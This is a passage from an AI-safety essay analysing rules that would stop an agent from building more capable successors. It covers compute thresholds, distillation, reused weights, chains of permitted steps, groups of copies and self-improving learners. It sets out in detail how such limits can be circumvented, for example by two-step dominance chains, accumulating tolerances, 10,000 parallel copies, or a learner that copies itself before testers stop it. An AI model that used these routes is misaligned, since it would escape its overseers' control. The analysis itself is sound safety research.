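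Correcting for efficiency with one multiplier would not solve the problem either, because an algorithm's efficiency gain can depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. A small trial run of that algorithm would greatly understate what the full run could achieve.

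Fixed limits on other resources also loosen over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures gains in the efficiency of running models from the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after allowing for cheaper hardware. For graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli uses a gain of about 3.2 times a year, so a fixed limit on inference compute would allow roughly ten times as much work after two years. A spending limit loosens faster than a limit on training compute because chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year, which is a further factor of 2.2 over two years.

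Whether legislators should raise or lower a fixed threshold depends on its purpose. The compute that goes into frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so legislators have to keep raising a threshold meant to capture only the leading models, or it soon captures many others. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Legislators have to lower a threshold meant to keep out a fixed level of danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

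### Better algorithms

An agent can adopt a better method that already exists, without waiting for the field to progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. At the extreme, an agent built with the least efficient method could build a successor with 61 times its own effective compute from the same number of operations. If methods become 6 times as efficient each year, that gain equals more than two years of progress.

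The same study also contains the best evidence for a compute limit. Training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. A limit on compute would therefore have blocked the main route to more capable models.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. It can give the student much of the teacher's ability with fewer resources than developing that ability from scratch would take.

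Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family. The distilled models needed orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same score on a competition mathematics benchmark, and several times less on graduate-level science questions. The reduction is probably also several-fold across a broad range of abilities, although the evidence is patchy.

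Distillation also makes a limit on memory less effective. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3 per cent on the mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3 per cent for R1, which has 671 billion parameters and so needs about 20 times as much memory. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but got less than half of R1's score on the science questions.

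A student model rarely surpasses its teacher in every capability, so an agent that distills only itself is unlikely to produce a stronger successor. The danger arises when the agent can access a stronger model, for instance through a public service. Distillation also takes the fewest resources when the skill is narrow, which makes it an efficient way to build the planner that attacks networks.

### Reuse of existing weights

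A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without training anything, and an agent that does so has started a successor. If the rule counts only the compute the agent itself spends on training, the count for that successor is zero.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Any agent weaker than the best open-weight model could therefore get a stronger successor by downloading that model.

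Improving such a model also takes little compute. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

The remedy is to count all the compute that ever went into the weights, whoever paid for it, including the compute used to train the downloaded model. But developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so the agent or its overseers would have to rely on estimates. Distillation would also remain a gap unless the rule counted the compute that went into the teacher model.

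### Shifting work from training to running

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. Reasoning models work longer by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer.

Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to a hundred times more training compute reduces the inference compute needed by about a factor of ten. Conversely, a successor trained with only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute could make up for it by using ten times as much compute on each task, at least within a certain range.

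Training compute alone can be a poor guide to a model's capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI spending more on the later stages of training a smaller model. If GPT-4.5 had built GPT-5, a rule limiting successors to their predecessor's training compute would probably have permitted it.

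Capping inference compute as well as training compute prevents a successor from making up for less training with more inference. The successor could still use both kinds of compute more efficiently.

### How often a quantilizer would use these gaps

Efficient training, distillation and downloaded weights all save money, so a base distribution drawn from engineers may give these gaps a high probability, as it may for specialized systems under an index limit.

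In the example with 1,000 equally likely plans and q = 0.05, suppose that 18 of the 25 dangerous plans need more training compute than the builder's own training used. The limit removes them, and the agent chooses among about 49 plans, seven of which are dangerous. The chance of a dangerous successor is about 14 per cent. Two years later, better methods bring nine of the 18 within the limit. If the limit and everything else stay the same, the chance rises to about 32 per cent.

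### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds were never meant to define capability. Recital 111, as published by Mishcon de Reya, describes the EU's threshold as an initial one that regulators should supplement with benchmarks and adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Anthropic's fourfold trigger likewise only started further tests.

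This is a good reply, because a filter that catches too many systems causes some unnecessary testing, whereas an equally broad definition forbids harmless successors. Designers can therefore set the filter's threshold well below the level that worries them. For example, an agent might have to test any successor trained with more than a hundredth of the compute used to train the agent itself, but could build anything below that threshold without testing it.

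Even so, the margin shrinks as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a successor just below the line will have as much effective compute as its builder after two years, or after about 14 months using MIRI's estimate. A filter also doesn't catch a small, specialized system that is dangerous from the start, so it works best alongside a rule that covers dangerous abilities directly.

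### Verdicts on the four test successors

The table sets the ceiling at the builder's own level. Training compute includes the compute used to train any reused weights. Effective compute follows Anthropic's old definition, with tests across many domains. Both planners are small programs.

| Successor | Training compute | Operations per second when running | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Permits | Permits | Permits |
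| Planner for train timetables | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Planner for network attacks | Permits | Permits | Depends on the weight of hacking tests |
| Generalist | Permits if training is efficient enough | Permits if it runs efficiently enough | Forbids |
| Fast copy | Permits | Forbids | Permits |

The raw limits treat the two planners alike because attacking a network need not take more computation than making a timetable. A limit on effective compute rules out the generalist for the same reason a limit on a capability index does, because effective compute is a test score expressed in units of compute.

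The fast copy has the same weights as its builder, and so the same training compute, but it performs 100 times as many operations per second. It uses the same amount of compute per task as its builder, so the limit has to be on compute per second to stop it. Even then, the builder could start 100 copies at normal speed unless the limit applied to their combined compute.

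## Successors that learn, multiply or build successors of their own

Nearly every rule so far relies on testing one successor once and comparing it with the agent that built it. Rules that work for a single comparison may fail if the successor goes on to build others, works alongside copies of itself, or keeps improving after the test.

### Chains of permitted steps

Suppose the successor that scores 95 in programming and 55 in persuasion follows the dominance ban too and builds a system of its own.

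| System | Programming | Persuasion | Relation to its builder | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| First successor | 95 | 55 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Second successor | 94 | 94 | Incomparable | Dominates |

The ban permits the second successor because it is one point worse at programming than the system that built it. But it is 34 points better than the original in both domains. Under the ban, the original could not have built it directly, but two permitted steps lead to it.

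Adding domains doesn't increase the number of generations needed to reach high scores in all of them. With ten domains, the original can build a system that scores 100 in nine and 59 in the tenth. That system can then build one that scores 99 in one of the nine and 100 in everything else. The weakness that gets a generalist past the ban therefore has to last only one generation.

The ban fails because "does not dominate" is not transitive. Even if no system dominates its builder, the last system can still dominate the first. Majority voting is not transitive either, as the three-step climb under that rule showed. The ceiling rule and an exact index limit are transitive. Under the ceiling rule, for example, no system is better than its builder in any domain, so no descendant is better than the original in any domain.

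Even these two limits need a tolerance for errors in test scores, and the tolerances add up over generations. If each system's index may be 1 per cent higher than its builder's, the index can double in 70 generations, because 1.01^70 is about 2. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, a tolerance of 2 points per generation would allow a rise of 20 points in ten generations, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

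The ceiling rule also allows capability to drift upward. In the earlier example with ten domains and a margin of 7 points, a successor that is truly 3 points better in every domain passes about half the time. Twelve such steps raise every score from 60 to 96, and an agent that tries again after each failure needs about 25 attempts to complete them.

Long chains of successors are already practical for software agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program over 80 rounds. In each round, an agent from a growing archive studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model did not change, so the gain would not have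 triggered a limit on training compute. If a rule let each generation be up to 1 per cent better than the last, an agent could make the same gain in 93 permitted steps.

The archive also keeps agents that score poorly, because some of them lead to better descendants much later. A version that always built on the newest agent did worse. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that a later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, is based on a similar observation that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to the value of its descendants. That system therefore rates an agent by the combined results of all its descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). A rule about successors could also rate them this way, but someone would have to build the descendants first or predict how they would turn out.

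The chance that a mild optimizer sets off such a chain depends largely on whether its first successor is also mild. Suppose engineers would take each of the two steps in the table with a probability of one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 takes the first step at most 2 per cent of the time. If the first successor is also a quantilizer with the same q, the chance of both steps is at most 2 per cent of 2 per cent, or one in 2,500. If the first successor is a maximizer and the second step serves its goal, it always takes that step, so the chance of both steps is the same as the chance of the first. None of the capability rules depends on which kind of successor the agent has built.

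### Comparing every descendant with the original

One fix is to compare each new system with the original agent's profile rather than with its immediate builder's. The system that scores 94 and 94 then violates the dominance ban, and tolerances no longer accumulate across generations. With the same ten domains and 7-point margin, a descendant that is truly 9 points better than the original in every domain would pass about once in 1.6 million tests. The EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's former fourfold trigger both limited drift similarly, by measuring new models against one that had gone through a full assessment.

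A fixed comparison prevents descendants from going beyond what the original could have built in one step, but it doesn't make that one step safer. Under the dominance ban, the original can still build a system that scores 100 in nine domains and 59 in the tenth. Its descendants can stay at that level forever, and each can have a different weak domain.

If testers find better ways to bring out a system's abilities, they have to retest the original with the same methods, or newer systems will look stronger than they are. Engineers will eventually replace the original for good reasons, and someone other than the agent has to decide when a new baseline applies. The rule must also bind later systems that the original doesn't build directly, so the original would have to build only successors that follow the rule and pass it on, which is harder to verify than a test score.

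### Groups of permitted successors

Even with a fixed baseline, the dominance ban tests each descendant separately. Suppose the original builds the system that scores 95 and 55 and another that scores 55 and 95. The ban permits both, but if each job goes to the system that is better at it, the pair scores 95 in both domains and would dominate the original.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear in this form. They call it "patchwork AGI". The argument runs as follows:

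1. AI agents have uneven skills, and they differ in the tools they can use.
2. They can delegate to one another. To write a financial report, one agent can search for company filings, a second can extract the figures and a third can analyze the trends, while a coordinator assembles the result.
3. Businesses have a reason to use many cheap specialists, because the best general model costs more than most tasks justify.
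4. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and combine their skills.

A network could thus become generally capable even if none of its members is, and people might not notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues add that the change could be sudden if someone introduced a better orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to agents. This is a serious problem for rules about successors, because an orchestrator may be good only at matching tasks to agents and so look harmless on its own.

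The patchwork hypothesis is about a future network, and Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that today's agents form one. But a single builder needs much less than they describe, because it can design all the members to fit together and needs no market to coordinate them.

Complementary skills do not combine automatically, though. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues had teams of four language models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams did 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The models tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and larger teams did this more. So if two systems with opposite strengths each score 95 in one domain and 55 in the other, they may score well below 95 in both when they debate every question. A builder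 can avoid this by sending each task to the right specialist, which these teams had no fixed procedure for doing.

### Ten thousand copies

The ceiling rule forbids both specialists but permits any number of exact copies of the builder. A hundred copies can try many approaches at once, but unlike one copy that runs 100 times as fast, they can't speed up work in which every step depends on the one before.

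If success is easy to recognize, increasing the number of copies can alone make a large difference. Suppose one copy has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a certain network each time it tries. A test with five attempts has only a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing this ability. If 1,000 copies each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 copies it is 99.995 per cent.

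The largest example so far comes from mathematics. In September 2026, a group of AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In the equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. That is about 100 years of nonstop work for one agent. A related problem about fluids without viscosity took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about seven months for one agent.

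Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", so cost may limit such efforts for now.

OpenAI describes no comparable run with a single agent, so nobody can tell how much the number of agents contributed. The underlying model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched to a further trained version during the run. Staff also moved agents from other problems and passed the most useful insights from one group to another. But a single agent working at the same speed could not have done a century of work in four days. If one of these agents had started the rest, each would have been roughly its equal, so a ceiling rule that compares agents one at a time would have permitted them all.

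### When more agents help and when they hurt

Controlled experiments give a better idea of what having many agents contributes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 long, automatically scored tasks, including writing fast programs for graphics chips and finding exploits for a web browser. They compared the best result from 100 separate agents with the best from ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average.

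The contrast with a single agent is much greater. On a task that involved turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, one agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0, and the best of ten teams 54.8. Evaluators who tested only one agent would have learned very little about what 100 could do.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

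μ + σ√(2 ln N).

The second term grows slowly. By a more exact calculation, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. Cooperation raises the mean, but only up to a point. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a single team did worse with 100 members than with 64.

Groups of weak systems can also beat a strong one. The agents in these experiments ran on a model with 27 billion parameters, small enough that a team of ten cost about as much as one or two runs of the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol runs, teams of the small model did better on four of eight tasks. A builder could therefore obey the ceiling rule with every successor it makes and still end up with a group that outperforms the builder.

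Other experiments had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four that worked separately, and *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) increased the number of agents from one to eight.

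| Study | Task | Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Financial analysis | One agent to a team with a coordinator | +81% |
| Kim and colleagues | Planning in the game Minecraft | One agent to various teams | −39% to −70% |
| *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* | A programming contest problem | One agent to four | +21% |
| *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* | Research on a small language model | One agent to four | None |
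| *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* | Logical reasoning | One agent to eight | −27% |

Teams help more in finance than in Minecraft because agents can search for different financial documents at the same time, whereas crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, so extra agents mostly add messages. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, which is the right comparison for a company deciding how to spend money but understates what a builder gains by starting extra copies on spare computers.

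A group of AIs that is no better than its builder today could become much better with a new method of coordination, even if no member changes. For example, AI programmers who work on the same code often hinder one another by making conflicting changes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that resolves each conflict as it arises. With this system, results improved steadily as the number of programmers increased from two to eight. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the work took about 13 hours in each case.

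### Judging the group as one successor

A rule can close this gap by treating everything an agent has running as a single successor and comparing the whole group with the original. The dominance ban would then forbid the two specialists if they work well together, and the ceiling rule would forbid the 10,000 copies. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone.

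Testing groups of successors is difficult because there are so many of them. Twenty successors can form more than a million groups, and each can organize itself in many ways. Membership is also unclear, since a successor can hire agents that its builder never made. A cap on the total computing power of all the agent's successors is cruder than testing groups but much easier to check. It would rule out an effort on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run, but it would miss a few specialists whose skills complement each other.

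The Code of Practice only partly covers groups. It compares a new model with a reference model as single model versions, so the benchmark condition doesn't apply to a group. But the Code lists interactions with other AI models and the ability to run many instances in parallel as possible sources of risk, so the condition on other known differences may cover a group.

A mild optimizer could easily end up with a group, because engineers routinely start many copies of a program. If one plan in twenty under the base distribution starts a large group, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may choose such a plan every time, and the usual bound gives no protection against this.

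### Systems that improve after the test

A neural network starts with random weights and can do nothing useful until it is trained. A rule that tested a successor only at the moment the agent switched it on would permit any training run that starts from random weights. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves also started with random weights, and they became superhuman.

A successor can also improve after its initial training, for example if engineers train it further, give it better tools or let it work longer. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent more than doubled its score by changing its own tools and working methods. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists similar gains by other systems that edit their own code, including a rise from 17 to 53 per cent on another selection of SWE-bench tasks.

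McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of longer running time. They tested up to 12 models with far more tokens than usual and let them submit several answers per task. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
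| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points on the first two benchmarks. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Test scores can thus understate what a system can do.

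Even more important for comparing a builder with its successor, newer models usually made better use of large budgets. An old builder and a new successor may therefore tie on a short test but score far apart on a long one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of equal budgets, which would also suit a rule about successors.

More time does not always help. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours, the same total running time as one agent working for twelve, gained more than 5 points.

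### Present or reachable ability

A rule could limit either what a successor can do now or what it could become able to do. If it limits only present ability, it permits any system that starts out weak enough, however much that system could later learn. But if it covers everything a system could ever become, it forbids almost every system, since even an untrained network might become nearly anything with enough training.

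A usable definition lies between these extremes and counts what a system could achieve with a fixed amount of time, computing power and a fixed set of tools. The builder should get the same allowance. Suppose a builder solves 40 per cent of software tasks, and its successor solves 20 per cent but could reach 50 by editing its own code. The successor looks as if it would overtake the builder after editing. But if the builder could reach 60 per cent with the same amount of editing, the successor is weaker both before and after editing.

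The rule should look ahead by at least the time between tests. Suppose the builder scores 60, and a learner starts at 20 and gains 5 points a week. Testers test the learner every four weeks and stop it if it breaks the rule.

| Week | Learner's score | Rule on present ability | Rule that looks four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Permits | Permits, expects 40 |
| 4 | 40 | Permits | Permits, expects 60 |
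| 8 | 60 | Permits | Stops it, expects 80 |
| 12 | 80 | Stops it | Already stopped |

Under a rule based on present ability, the learner is stronger than its builder for almost four weeks before anyone stops it. By then, it may have copied itself or persuaded someone to keep it running. A rule based on predicted ability stops it in time, provided the prediction is right.

The Code of Practice combines repeated tests with some forecasting. When a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. It must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. If further training, new tools or longer running time materially change what the model can do, the company must update its risk report, and if the change is deliberate, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. This is sensible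 for companies that control their models, but an agent that starts a self-improving successor may not control it. The proposed American ban on superintelligence instead directly counts what a system could do after an "easy" modification.

### Predicting a system that can outthink its builder

Looking ahead requires the builder to predict what its successor will do, which gets harder as the successor gets better. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a system whose exact decisions one can't foresee. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win.

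A builder in the same position can know a successor's goal without knowing how it will pursue it. That is enough for chess, where the rules fix what a player can do. It is much less reassuring for a system with internet access, because the possible side effects depend on the plan the system finds. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a supervision problem, in which an agent is a poor supervisor for a helper more capable than itself.

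Fallenstein and Soares, whose work MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces, studied how an agent could reason reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent. One difficulty is that an agent is logically inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves. *Embedded Agency* notes that the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. These results offer little reassurance, because a satisficer may readily approve a maximizer as its successor.

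A strict ceiling avoids much of this difficulty, because a successor that is no better than its builder in any domain is unlikely to find plans its builder could not understand. The difficulty remains for successors that surpass their builder in one domain, for groups of successors and for successors that learn, and in these cases the builder's forecasts are least reliable where the successor is strongest.

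Uncertainty should therefore make the limit stricter. Suppose a builder scores 60 and its forecasts of a learner's eventual score have a standard error of 10 points. To keep the chance of exceeding 60 in one domain below 5 per cent, the forecast must be no higher than about 44. If the rule covers ten domains with independent errors, and the chance of exceeding 60 in any of them must stay below 5 per cent, every forecast must be no higher than about 34. A builder that understands its successor poorly may have to build something much weaker than itself.

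### Verdicts on chains, groups and learners

The table shows how three rules apply to the main cases. The strictest rule treats everything the agent and its descendants have running as one group and compares that group with the original agent. It also counts what the group could reach before the next test.

| Case | Dominance ban, one successor at a time | Ceiling rule, one successor at a time | Ceiling rule, whole group and reachable ability |
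|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 to 95, 55 to 94, 94 | Permits | Forbids the first step | Forbids the first step |
| Many small gains within the tolerance | Permits | Permits | Stops them once they add up |
| Two complementary specialists | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| 10,000 copies of the builder | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Learner that is weak at first | Permits | Permits | Forbids if it could overtake the original before the next test |

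The strictest rule covers every case, but an agent that followed it in all domains could hardly use successors. Even starting a second copy would break the rule, because two copies can do more routine work in a day than one. The rule is more practical if it covers only a short list of dangerous abilities. An agent could then start 1,000 copies to plan train timetables, as long as their tools and access wouldn't let them attack a network better together than the original could alone.
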